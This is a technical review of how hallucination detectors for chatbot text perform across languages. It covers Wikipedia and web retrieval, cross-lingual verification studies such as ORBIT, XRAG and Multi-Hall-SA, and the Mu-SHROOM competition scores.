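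A detector can also discard evidence that its reference contains. Many systems index only the running text of Wikipedia and drop the tables and information boxes, which hold facts such as heights and dates. Shen and colleagues tested the effect with an embedding retriever and an NLI verifier. Without tables and boxes, recall at 5 fell from 0.83 to 0.71, and verdict accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.2%. Adding this material back to the index takes less work than finding a new corpus.

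### English summaries checked against other editions

Chataigner and colleagues compared Wikipedia editions directly, using the summaries of 485 well-known people who had articles in all 19 languages studied. An OpenAI model translated the non-English summaries into English, and Mistral-7B checked their claims against the English summary of the same person. The translated summaries scored much lower than the 90 to 100% that English summaries usually got when checked against themselves.

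The software did not separate contradictions from facts that the English summary left out. A summary contains only a small part of the article, so some of the missing facts may appear further down. Translation errors and Mistral's mistakes would also lower the scores. The comparison shows that editors summarise the same life differently, but it probably overstates how much the full English Wikipedia lacks.

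However, the choice of people favoured English. American citizens and English speakers dominate the sample, and everyone in it is famous enough to have an article even in the Javanese edition, which had only about 73,000 articles. A sample of Tamil film directors or Tanzanian members of parliament would have included people with no English article, for whom an English-only detector would find almost no evidence.

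The researchers also checked chatbots' biographies against both the English summary (after translation) and the native one. Scores were lower with the native summary by 11 percentage points in high-resource languages, 14 in medium-resource ones and 3 in low-resource ones. Poorer coverage in the native editions may explain some of the drop, but the native test also required Mistral to split and judge text in other languages, and it often translated claims into English without being told to. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from the native summaries and how much from Mistral's handling of other languages.

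### Article length

Shafayat and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference better by doing all the checking in English. They used biographies of 157 people in which Min and colleagues' annotators had already labelled the claims. GPT-3.5 translated the articles on these people into English from eight other Wikipedia editions, and the detector used each edition in turn as its reference.

With English Wikipedia, the detector's average score was almost the same as the human score. The error was larger with the French, Spanish and German editions, and larger still with the Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali ones. The error shrank roughly in proportion to article length. The editions covered different numbers of the 157 people, so some of the differences between languages may come from who was included.

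Long articles in the native language were better references, but even these were much shorter than their English counterparts. For each language, the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 people from its Wikipedia and, among those who also had an English article, kept the 100 with the longest native-language articles. The table gives average lengths in words, after translation into English.

| Native edition | Native article | English article on the same people | English ÷ native |
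|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 | 1.7 |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 | 1.8 |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 | 2.1 |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 | 2.1 |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 | 3.4 |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 | 5.8 |

The Bengali articles are nearly as long as the Arabic ones, even though the Bengali Wikipedia has far fewer articles, because the selection kept only the longest biographies in each edition. The typical Bengali article is therefore probably a much poorer reference than the table suggests.

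The test on these longer articles could show that a native edition was worse than the English one, but not that it was better. The chatbot wrote the biographies in English, so they probably contained mostly facts that English sources report. The researchers also treated the score from English Wikipedia as the correct one. If a native article had confirmed a true claim that the English article left out, the resulting gap between the two scores would have counted as an error of the native edition.

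### Local and international subjects

Vu and colleagues avoided this problem by using their internet-based labels for 32 people per language. They compared detectors that searched the native-language Wikipedia with detectors that searched the English one. They grouped the people by fame and by whether they were local (from a region where people speak the language) or international.

For well-known local people, the native Wikipedia was a better reference than the English one in Spanish and Arabic. In Bengali, the English Wikipedia was better for every group, including local people. Good coverage seems to require both interest in a subject and enough editors to write about it. Bengali editors presumably care about Bengali politicians as much as Spanish editors do about Spanish ones, but they have produced far less text. Chataigner and colleagues report that the Arabic Wikipedia had about eight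 times as many articles as the Bengali, and the Spanish nearly thirteen times as many.

With 32 people in each language, the groups contain eight people or fewer on average. There are many more claims than people, but all the claims in a biography depend on the same few articles, so one unusually good or bad article can shift a group's result. The finding about Bengali is somewhat more reliable because it held in every group.

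These results suggest that detectors shouldn't follow the same rule for every language. A detector for Spanish text about a Chilean senator should search the Spanish Wikipedia, while one for Bengali text should search the English edition even when the subject is local. A detector that can run two searches can check both editions, which is useful because English Wikipedia may lack a particular fact that the Bengali edition contains, even if it is the better reference overall.

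### More passages or the whole web

Vu and colleagues also tried giving the verifier more evidence, which greatly improved the results for Bengali biographies written by Gemini Pro 1.0. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the labels based on the internet. The third row is for human judges who could consult only Wikipedia.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 passages from the Bengali Wikipedia | 60.6% |
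| 20 passages from the Bengali Wikipedia | 69.1% |
| Wikipedia, read by human judges | 74.1% |
| Web search | 86.8% |

People who could look through the articles themselves agreed with the internet labels on about 74% of the claims, which is a rough upper limit for a detector that uses this Wikipedia. With 8 passages, the software scored 13.5 points lower because of poor retrieval and wrong verdicts. Raising the number of passages to 20 recovered 8.5 of those points. Better search might have recovered the other 5, but going much beyond 74% would have required another source.

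Extending the coverage formula to include the verifier's mistakes gives similar results. About 82% of the claims were true, and the human judges were wrong on 25.9% of all claims. If those errors were all true claims that Wikipedia did not support, Wikipedia covered (82 − 25.9) / 82 = 68% of the true claims. The software with 8 passages accepted 53% of the true claims, or about 77% of those that Wikipedia covered. Perfect search and verdicts would therefore have raised the share accepted from 53% to 68%, and accepting the rest would have required complete coverage. This is only an estimate, since some of the human errors may have been false claims that Wikipedia wrongly supported.

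Accuracy gives little idea of what a user would experience. The next table shows the results as flags per 1,000 claims, about 180 of which were hallucinations.

| Per 1,000 claims | 8 Wikipedia passages | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 562 | 244 |
| Correct flags | 174 | 146 |
| False alarms | 388 | 98 |
| Missed hallucinations | 6 | 34 |
| Precision | 31% | 60% |
| Recall | 97% | 81% |

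With 8 passages, false alarms made up 38.8% of all claims, and fewer than a third of the detector's flags were correct. Its recall was 97%, partly because it flagged more than half of the text. Flagging the same number of claims at random would have caught 56% of the hallucinations.

Web search removed 290 false alarms but missed 28 more hallucinations. This is usually better for someone who checks every flag by hand, since they would examine 244 claims to find 146 errors instead of 562 to find 174. For a medical leaflet, where one missed error could injure someone, checking the longer list might be worth the work. A detector could serve both uses by ranking the flags, with claims that neither source supports at the top.

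The extra misses probably result from searching more text. The web contains more pages that repeat a common mistake or describe someone else with the same name, and the verifier can take either as support for a false claim. A small encyclopedia seldom supports false claims because it has too little text to support many claims, true or false.

The test may also overstate the accuracy of detectors that use web search, because the annotators used the internet to label the text too. If the annotators and the detector relied on the same inaccurate page, the detector's wrong verdict would count as correct.

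### Combining several editions

A detector can search several Wikipedias together instead of just one edition or the whole web. Shafayat and colleagues joined the translated articles on each person into one longer reference. The average error was close to zero when they combined the Spanish, French and German articles, and also when they combined all eight non-English editions. Combining the Asian editions left an error of about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect FActScore. This was better than any Asian edition alone and close to the results for single European editions.

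These results show that most of the facts in those biographies were available outside English Wikipedia. They don't show that the detector judged every claim correctly, because false claims it accepted with the longer reference could offset true claims it still rejected. Combining editions doesn't help when a person has only one short article in one language, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also ignored contradictions between editions. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that tables on the same topic disagree across languages because editors write and update each edition independently. If the French article on Skarn Light gives a height of 31 metres and the German article gives 13, a reference that combines the two supports both figures. The verdict may then depend on which passage the retriever ranks first.

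Even a single edition contains contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for them within the English Wikipedia, and estimated that at least 3.3% of its facts contradict another. Among datasets built from Wikipedia, such contradictions affected 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, and 4.0% of those in AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. At least one side of a real contradiction must be wrong, so some of a detector's errors come from the text it treats as correct.

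When Wikipedia editions disagree, a detector could follow the majority, but this works only if the editions are independent, and many are not. *MegaWika* (2023) traces the web sources that 50 Wikipedia editions cite. In the 49 non-English editions, 48% of these citations were to English pages and another 19% were to pages in another foreign language. Arabic Wikipedia cited Arabic websites only 9% of the time, and Chinese Wikipedia cited Chinese ones 12%. For Xhosa, Pashto and Khmer, nearly 90% of citations were to English pages.

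If an English newspaper prints a wrong date, editors of five Wikipedias may copy it, and the five matching articles then amount to one source. The citations also suggest why some native editions add little local knowledge, since editors who work from English pages will mostly reproduce what those pages contain. A more cautious detector would pass contradictory passages to the verifier with their sources and report the disagreement to the user instead of counting votes.

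### Searching the web in several languages

Web search can reach local newspapers, government sites and other sources that no Wikipedia editor has used, but an English query tends to return English pages. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that repeats its web search in another language. In one test, the researchers had it search in both languages for every claim and compared the results with the English evidence that human fact-checkers had used. The cosine similarity between the two sets of evidence never exceeded 0.85, so the extra searches did not simply return translations of the same evidence.

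A page about an unrelated subject would also have a low similarity, so low similarity doesn't show that new text is useful. Better evidence is that the extra languages considerably improved the system's accuracy on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that lists details such as where each claim was made and by whom. These details help the system choose a language. But when it could choose any language, it mostly chose Spanish, Chinese and French, which have many websites. Speakers of Twi or Wolof, who would benefit most from evidence outside Wikipedia, have the fewest web pages to search.

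Unlike a fixed corpus, web search results also change from day to day, so the same detector can give a different verdict next week, and other researchers can't repeat the test exactly. Some pages copy Wikipedia, including its errors, and others may contain chatbot-written text. In the worst case, the search finds a page where someone has posted the hallucination that the detector is checking, and the verifier counts it as confirmation.

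A list of trusted sites reduces these risks but brings back the coverage problem. A list made up mainly of large English-language outlets will exclude many of the local sources that made web search attractive. HalluSearch involves the same compromise because it prioritizes reputable sources, starting with Wikipedia. For local subjects, people who know the country's media would have to help choose the sites.

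### Background written by a model

A language model can also fill a gap in the reference by writing background text, as HalluSearch does when its searches fail. This takes little compute and works in any language the model can write. It can help when the model has learned a fact from a source the retriever cannot reach, such as a book.

Checking text against Wikipedia is least reliable in the languages where models hallucinate most. Shen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about 2,000 Wikidata facts, and it answered falsely 22% of the time in English and 44% in the least-resourced languages. It refused fewer than 3% of the questions. When a search for an obscure Wolof singer returns nothing, the detector can report that, but a model asked about the singer will usually write a plausible biography.

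Newer models know more than GPT-4o, so the error rates should be lower now. Sampling several background texts and keeping only the details they share would remove some guesses but not consistent errors.

A detector can also ask the model directly whether a claim is true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests this kind of checking on claims in 25 languages and on claims about little-known subjects. The detector should label verdicts from the model alone separately from those based on Wikipedia or the web, because users can open a cited page and check it but can't look up what the model learned in training.

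## Judging a claim against evidence in another language

The verifier can be wrong even when the retriever has found the right passage. It has to decide whether an English passage supports a claim in French or Thai, and small language models are less accurate at this than at comparing two English texts.

### What has to match

For the claim "Le phare de Skarn a ouvert en 1817", the verifier has to match "phare de Skarn" to "Skarn Light", translate "a ouvert" as "opened", and detect that 1817 differs from the article's 1871. Comparing the years is easy here because French and English write them in the same way. A Thai text might give the opening year as 2414, because the Thai calendar runs 543 years ahead of the Western one. That claim would be true even though its digits differ from the article's. Punctuation can also cause errors, since "1.500" means one and a half in English and fifteen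 hundred in German.

A negative word doesn't always make a sentence negative. "Le phare n'a ouvert qu'en 1871" contains the French negative particle, but it means that the lighthouse opened only in 1871, so an English article that gives 1871 as the opening year supports it. Claims can also be ambiguous about time. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the same sentence can mean that a woman is or was the captain of a team. If the English article says she was captain until 2019, the verifier needs the surrounding text to judge the claim.

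Verifiers also make such mistakes within one language. Vu and colleagues give the example of a Spanish claim that the footballer "Rodrygo Goes de Souza" was born on 9 January 2001. The Spanish passage gave the same date, but Gemini Pro rejected the claim, perhaps because the passage gave his name as "Rodrygo Silva de Goes". In another case, a verifier accepted the claim about Al Capone's heart attack, although according to the article he died of pneumonia after a stroke.

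### Nine languages in 81 combinations

*ORBIT*, from November 2026, separates the effect of the claim's language from the effect of the evidence's language. The researchers started with 2,442 English claims, each with a text and images as evidence, and translated the claims and texts into eight other languages with Google's translation service. They then paired every claim language with every evidence language, for a total of 81 combinations. For each combination, a model labeled the same claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

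The main model was Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model that processes text and images. The table gives its accuracy for 25 of the combinations.

| Language | Claim in this language, English evidence | English claim, evidence in this language | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Spanish | 54.6% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Russian | 54.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Vietnamese | 54.1% | 51.7% | 50.7% |
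| Japanese | 54.5% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| Javanese | 48.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Welsh | 46.4% | 43.2% | 42.5% |
| Māori | 42.8% | 38.7% | 35.4% |
| Tigrinya | 40.1% | 37.0% | 35.0% |

With English evidence, the model did about as well on Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese and Japanese claims as on English ones. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the differences among these languages could be due to chance. For the other four languages, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points.

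These losses are more serious than they look, because a model that always answered "refuted" would be right 34% of the time. Qwen3-VL beat that figure by 21 points when both claim and evidence were in English, by 6 with a Tigrinya claim and English evidence, and by only 3 with an English claim and Tigrinya evidence.

English evidence gave better results than evidence in the claim's own language for all eight languages. The gain ranged from half a point in Spanish to seven points in Māori. Two other small models, Gemma 4 E2B and LFM2-VL 3B, showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 cases; the exception was LFM2-VL with Spanish claims. A detector built on a model of this size should therefore leave its English passages untranslated.

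Translating the evidence into English removes only part of the loss. The researchers conclude that the language of the evidence is the main cause of the errors, because evidence passages are longer and contain the facts needed for the verdict. But the claim's language had almost as large an effect. In Tigrinya, 18 points were lost when only the evidence was translated into that language and 15 when only the claim was. In Javanese, the losses were 7.3 and 6.7 points. Translating the claim into English as well could recover the loss caused by its language if the translation were perfect.

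Scores fell especially sharply when the claim and evidence were in different low-resource languages. Welsh claims scored 42.5% with Welsh evidence but 37.2% with Javanese evidence, and Javanese claims scored 45.2% with Javanese evidence but 37.1% with Welsh. This matters for a detector that searches several Wikipedias at once, because it may retrieve evidence in a language other than the claim's.

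### How far the result extends

All the non-English texts were machine translations, so some of the apparent reading errors may be translation errors. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the translations, giving the Japanese evidence an average of 90 out of 100 and the Māori evidence 77. Even a model that understood Māori perfectly would have lost some accuracy on those passages. Claims written directly in Māori by a chatbot might be easier or harder to judge than translated ones.

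The images also complicate the comparison. Every combination used the same images, but the model may use them less well when the accompanying text is in a language it has rarely processed. The experiment can't separate this effect from a failure to understand the text itself, so a detector that checks text against Wikipedia passages might lose less accuracy.

The model was also a weak verifier even in English, where its accuracy was 55%. The accuracy figures don't separate false alarms from missed hallucinations.

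### Shifting a model's representations towards English

The ORBIT method itself tries to correct the model while it is running, without retraining it. Inside a language model, each piece of text is represented by a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The researchers took 372 items in English and in, say, Welsh, and recorded the average list for the evidence in each version. The difference

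v = average over items of (English representation − Welsh representation)

is a rough measure of how far Welsh text lies from its English equivalent. When the model later reads Welsh evidence, the software adds a small multiple of v to the representation of every piece of that text at the eighth layer. It makes a separate correction for claims.

For evidence in the four low-resource languages, ORBIT raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 2.1 points on average, Gemma's by 1.7 and LFM2-VL's by 3.9, but made processing 19% slower. Having Qwen3-VL translate everything into English before judging it took almost 20 times as long as judging it directly, and raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Using a small separate translation model raised accuracy by 0.7 points, though it did better than ORBIT for Tigrinya evidence. The researchers didn't test commercial translators, so these results don't show how well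 the best available translation would work.

The correction also made Qwen3-VL worse at identifying claims without enough evidence. With English evidence, its F1 for the "not enough information" label fell by 8.4 points, averaged over all claim languages. This would make a detector that abstains when evidence is missing less reliable, even though overall accuracy rose slightly.

The size of v may be more useful than the correction. Its correlation with accuracy across the evidence languages was −0.986, so the model tended to be less accurate with evidence in languages whose representations lay further from English. A team could therefore use a few hundred translated texts to estimate which languages the model will handle poorly, before paying anyone to label claims.

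### English news articles and questions in other languages

*ORBIT* tested only small models. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tested larger ones on a related task, answering questions from supplied news articles. In one of its two settings, all the articles were in English. Professionals translated 1,000 English questions into German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. For each question, a model received two articles that together contained the answer and six on similar topics that did not contain it.

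OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 62.4% of the English questions correctly and an average of 55.5% in the other languages, with little variation among them. Mistral-large fell from 43.3% in English to 18.9% in Arabic. However, answers in a different language from the question were marked wrong, and the models sometimes answered German or Chinese questions in English. Mistral-large did this most often, and GPT-4o was among the models that did it least. A verifier that only outputs "supported" or "refuted" can't make this mistake, so it might lose less accuracy.

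Irrelevant articles lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than the change of language did. With only the two useful articles, it answered 75.4% of the English questions correctly. Adding the six others lowered accuracy by 13 points, compared with 7 for putting the question into another language. Giving the verifier fewer and better passages may therefore improve a detector more than solving the language problem would.

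In the other setting, which mixed English articles with articles in the language of the question, GPT-4o scored 57.6% on average. Translating the question into English raised this to 58.3%, and translating the useful articles as well raised it to 61.2%. As in *ORBIT*, the evidence mattered more than the text it was compared with. These gains are small, and there were only 300 questions per language. The questions also require a model to combine facts from two articles, which is harder than most checks of a single claim, and the models date from 2024.

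### When the verifier relies on memory

A verifier can ignore its evidence and judge the claim from what it learned in training. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with native speakers about whether Wikipedia supported a claim in Spanish, Arabic or Bengali. In 132 of them, or 73%, GPT-4's verdict departed from the text it had been given. These cases fall into three groups:

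- In 100 cases, GPT-4 accepted a claim that Wikipedia did not support but that was true according to other sources.
- In 23, it accepted a claim that Wikipedia did not support and that was false.
- In 9, the passages settled the question and GPT-4 misread them.

In the first group of 100 verdicts, the verifiers accepted claims that were true but that Wikipedia didn't support. One verifier, for example, accepted that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had a big moustache, which the Arabic article didn't mention. The 23 false claims are more dangerous, because the detector misses these hallucinations while appearing to have checked them.

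Gemini Pro 1.0 departed from the text in 74 of its 180 errors, or 41%. It relied less on memory but misread the passages more often, in 33 cases. More of its errors also came from the retriever missing the evidence or the software dropping the table that contained it. All these passages came from the Wikipedia in the claim's language, so the counts don't show how often either model would ignore English evidence.

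The same study had GPT-4 judge claims without any evidence. The next table uses biographies written by Gemini and labels based on the whole internet. The shares of missed hallucinations are estimates calculated from GPT-4's accuracy, the share of claims it accepted and the share that were true.

| Language | Accuracy with Wikipedia | Accuracy from memory | Hallucinations missed with Wikipedia | Hallucinations missed from memory |
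|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 86.2% | 86.0% | 27% | 55% |
| Arabic | 85.9% | 75.3% | 20% | 70% |
| Bengali | 86.0% | 79.9% | 17% | 65% |

In Spanish, GPT-4 missed twice as many hallucinations without the evidence as with it. Its accuracy stayed the same because it also raised fewer false alarms about true claims that Wikipedia left out. A detector that silently falls back on memory can therefore score just as well on accuracy while missing many more hallucinations.

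The language of a claim also affects how a model judges it without evidence. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, created false versions by swapping the people, places or things in them, and had models judge both from memory. In English, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 80% of the true statements and rejected between 67% and 76% of the false ones, depending on how they were made. In Korean, it accepted 88% of the true statements but rejected only 25% to 30% of the false ones. Because it tended strongly to answer "true" in Korean, it would miss most hallucinations as a verifier when it had no evidence.

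Qwen3 8B had the opposite problem when judging the same Korean text against the same English Wikipedia. It rejected about 90% of the false Korean statements but accepted only 40% of the true ones, compared with 61% of true statements in English, so it would raise many false alarms. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash performed more evenly across languages, but it had also written the test sentences, which may have helped it.

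### Supplying facts in four South African languages

*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tests how much supplied facts help in languages that models handle poorly. It uses South African government pages in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, extracted facts from the pages and changed one detail in each, making the same change in each language version. One false statement gave people two years instead of six months to claim unemployment insurance. Each language had 3,500 statements, half of them false.

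Four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters first judged the statements without evidence. They detected up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in the South African languages than in English. Most of the extra errors were missed hallucinations. In the South African languages, the models missed 22% of the hallucinations they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English.

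The researchers then supplied up to five relevant facts for each statement, taken from databases with matching entries in English and the South African languages. They report that this cut the gap with English by 59.4% on average. Judging by their F1 scores, the reduction appears smaller, with the average gap falling from 12.6 points to 6.4, or about 49%.

How much the gap shrank depended heavily on the verifier. It fell from 12.0 to 4.3 points with Gemma 3, the best of the four, but only from 17.5 to 12.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, so that model still handled the languages poorly even when given the facts. The next table shows Gemma's F1 for each kind of error.

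| Detail changed | English, no facts supplied | South African languages, no facts supplied | South African languages, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 89.3% | 83.1% | 89.5% |
| Date or period | 85.3% | 72.4% | 85.6% |
| Place | 83.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| Person or organisation | 84.1% | 68.3% | 87.2% |

Numbers were the easiest to judge across languages, probably because they are often written the same way. Names of people and organisations were the hardest, and supplying facts helped most with these. With supplied facts, Gemma did slightly better in the South African languages than it had in English without them.

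This result is close to the best possible with evidence. Ralethe and Buys describe their retrieval as nearly perfect, which a search of Wikipedia would not be. The planted errors were also simpler than many real ones, since each statement had exactly one wrong detail.

### Natural language inference across languages

Detectors can use a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI) instead of a prompted language model. Kang and colleagues tested one on biographies in 19 languages. They compared each generated sentence with every sentence of the person's Wikipedia article in the same language and kept the highest support score and the highest contradiction score.

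In English and Chinese samples labelled by native speakers, the NLI support score had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of a sentence's facts that Wikipedia supported, compared with 0.21 for a count of shared words. The NLI correlation fell to 0.35 for sentences with only one fact, so NLI works less well for detectors that split text into single claims.

The contradiction score was much worse. It should rise as fewer facts have support, giving a strong negative correlation, but the correlation was 0.08 for sentences and −0.19 for single facts. One likely reason is that a long article contains many dates and places, so some sentence about another event will seem to contradict almost any claim. An NLI verifier of this kind is a poor choice for a detector that flags only contradictions.

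Kang and colleagues conclude that NLI fails in low-resource languages, but they had no human labels to test this. They compared the support score with a second automatic score, based on whether several generated biographies of the same person agreed. The two scores had a correlation of 0.55 in English and 0.05 in Korean. But the Korean biographies averaged only two words or word pieces, so there was hardly anything to check. The low correlation may reflect the quality of those texts more than that of the verifier.

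Shah has somewhat better evidence that small verifiers read some languages less well. Models in that study could raise their accuracy by answering "Refuted", but two larger models also scored the explanations given with the verdicts. With intact evidence, the explanations averaged 19.0 out of 25 for English claims, 17.6 for German, 15.4 for Greek and 13.5 for Romanian. A bias toward "Refuted" would not explain why the reasoning got worse in the same order.

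### Larger models

The gap between languages seems to be smaller in larger models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) had eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages on average, but 0.116 and 0.130 higher in the two smallest models.

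The 2024 comparison by Vu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since GPT-4 did as well in Bengali as in Spanish and the small Mistral model did not. *ORBIT* describes recent large commercial models as more robust across languages, citing their developers' reports, but it didn't test any of them as verifiers. Its 15-point loss on Tigrinya claims is therefore a warning about small models and not a good estimate for the largest models of 2026. Many fact-checking organisations use small models because they can run them on their own computers.

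A team can measure how much accuracy its own verifier loses by repeating part of the ORBIT experiment. The team would take English claims with known labels, have people translate them into the target language, leave the evidence in English and count how many verdicts change. Human translation would remove one of the main doubts about the original results, and counting true and false claims separately would show whether the extra errors are false alarms or missed hallucinations.

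## Detection accuracy and measured hallucination rates across languages

An error at one stage of a detector doesn't always make the final result wrong. A clumsy translation of the question can still lead the search to the right article, and a verifier with no evidence may reject a false claim because it has learned the correct fact. Errors can also compound, for example when the search misses an article and the verifier then relies on what it has learned about a similar name. To measure overall accuracy, researchers have to run complete detectors on text in several languages and compare the output with errors that people have marked.

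### The Mu-SHROOM test data

Mu-SHROOM, the competition in marking hallucinated spans, allows this comparison in 14 languages. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that 43 teams submitted 2,618 entries. For most languages, an organiser who knew the language read 200 Wikipedia pages and wrote one factual question about each. Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi had about 100 questions each. Open language models then answered every question several times under different settings, and the organiser picked one fluent answer per question that seemed to contain a hallucination. The answers came from 38 models in all.

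At least three annotators compared each answer with the Wikipedia page the question was based on and highlighted the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to make it correct. They could consult other Wikipedia articles but no other source. A true statement missing from Wikipedia could therefore count as a hallucination, so the competition's scoring doesn't fully penalise false alarms caused by gaps in Wikipedia's coverage.

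The annotators often disagreed about where an error begins and ends. To measure agreement, the organisers took every character that anyone marked, calculated the share of annotators who marked it, and averaged those shares. Suppose two of three annotators mark "1817" in the Skarn Light sentence and the third marks "in 1817". All three marked four of the seven characters and one marked the other three, so agreement is (4 × 3 + 3 × 1) / (3 × 7) = 0.71. If eleven of twelve annotators mark "1817" and one marks "in 1817", agreement is (4 × 12 + 3 × 1) / (12 × 7) = 0.61, even though a smaller share of annotators dissent. English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators than the other languages, which partly explains their low agreement. Some of the difference remained when the organisers recalculated agreement with fewer annotators.

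The official labels cover the characters that more than half of the annotators marked. A detector's score is the intersection over union (IoU) between the characters it marks and the labeled ones, averaged over the answers.

The questions and the models that answered them differed by language. About 75% of the Hindi questions, for example, had no equivalent in any other language. A higher score in Hindi than in Spanish could therefore come from easier questions, a model that makes more obvious mistakes, or annotators with different habits. The scores are much more useful for comparing detectors within a language than for comparing languages.

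### Scores in 14 languages

The table includes HalluSearch, the detector by Abdallah and El-Beltagy that relies on Google Search. All columns except the last give scores between 0 and 1.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Average team's IoU | Best team's IoU | HalluSearch's IoU | HalluSearch's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 14 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 13 |
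| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 12 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 13 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 20 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 6 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 8 |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 14 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 10 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13 |
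| Czech | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 12 |

English ranks eleventh by average score, although it has the largest Wikipedia and the most training text. One reason is that the share of text that is hallucinated varies by language. In Swedish, marking all the text as hallucinated scores 0.54, which is better than the average entry did. The best team beat that strategy by 0.34 in Spanish, 0.30 in English and 0.10 in Swedish. By that measure, Spanish goes from the worst of these three languages to the best.

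Disagreement among annotators also affects the scores, but less than one might infer from the table. Vázquez and colleagues found that detectors in every language tended to score higher on the individual answers that annotators agreed about, but the correlations were low, from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese.

Comparing HalluSearch with the other teams on the same questions removes some of the differences between languages. Its IoU was 0.17 above the average in English, 0.12 above it in Arabic and Czech, and almost exactly average in French and Farsi. Abdallah and El-Beltagy attribute its difficulties in Farsi and Basque to a shortage of web pages. The Farsi result fits this explanation, since the best team scored 0.71 and HalluSearch 0.44. But HalluSearch came sixth in Basque, and its worst rank was in French, which has plenty of web pages. The shortage may have hurt its results, but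 something else must have mattered at least as much.

A detector's ranking can also depend on the measure. Mu-SHROOM's second score was the correlation between the probability a detector gives each character and the share of annotators who marked it. ATLANTIS, the Airbus system that searches English Wikipedia, won in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 but had a correlation of 0.01. HalluSearch had a lower IoU there, 0.39, and a correlation of 0.45. The ATLANTIS spans were useful, so the near-zero correlation probably comes from the probabilities the team submitted with them.

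About 53% of entries used retrieved text. A randomly chosen entry with retrieval has a higher IoU than a randomly chosen entry without it about 70% of the time. This suggests that outside evidence helps, but teams that built a search system may also have used better models or spent more time on their prompts, so a comparison within one system is more informative.

### ATLANTIS with and without retrieval

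Kobus and colleagues ran two of their ATLANTIS detectors with and without passages retrieved from English Wikipedia. One prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with two worked examples. The other was a token classifier trained from the multilingual model XLM-R. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to rewrite answers with the errors marked, but reported its results only with retrieval.

| Detector | English | German | Spanish | French |
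|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without retrieval | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini with retrieval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| XLM-R without retrieval | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| XLM-R with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Llama with retrieval | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

English passages improved both detectors in all four languages. A crude fourth method, tested only in English, marked every word of the answer that didn't appear in the retrieved text. It scored 0.36, about the same as marking every word, so the retrieved text is of little use without a model to interpret it.

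The German results seem to contradict the idea that failed searches limited the final accuracy. Gemini scored 0.58 in German and 0.57 in English, even though the search had a MAP@5 of 0.63 in German and 0.81 in English. The French results are harder to interpret. Retrieval was weakest in French, with a MAP@5 of 0.62, and scores there improved the least with retrieval for both Gemini and XLM-R, but Llama's 0.63 in French is the highest score in the table.

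These results neither prove nor refute a retrieval limit, because the German answers were not translations of the English ones. Even without evidence, Gemini did better in German than in English, which suggests the German errors were easier to spot. The French ones may have been easier still for a trained detector, since XLM-R scored 0.50 in French with no passages and 0.27 in Spanish. Without a score for Llama alone, there is no way to tell how much of its 0.63 came from the English evidence and how much from training on 12,000 artificial French examples.

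The prompt could also hide failed searches, because Kobus and colleagues let Gemini rely on its own knowledge when the passages lacked the relevant facts or contradicted one another. If Gemini knew the answer to a German question, missing the article did not lower the final score. This is good for users, but it makes the search score a poor predictor of the final score.

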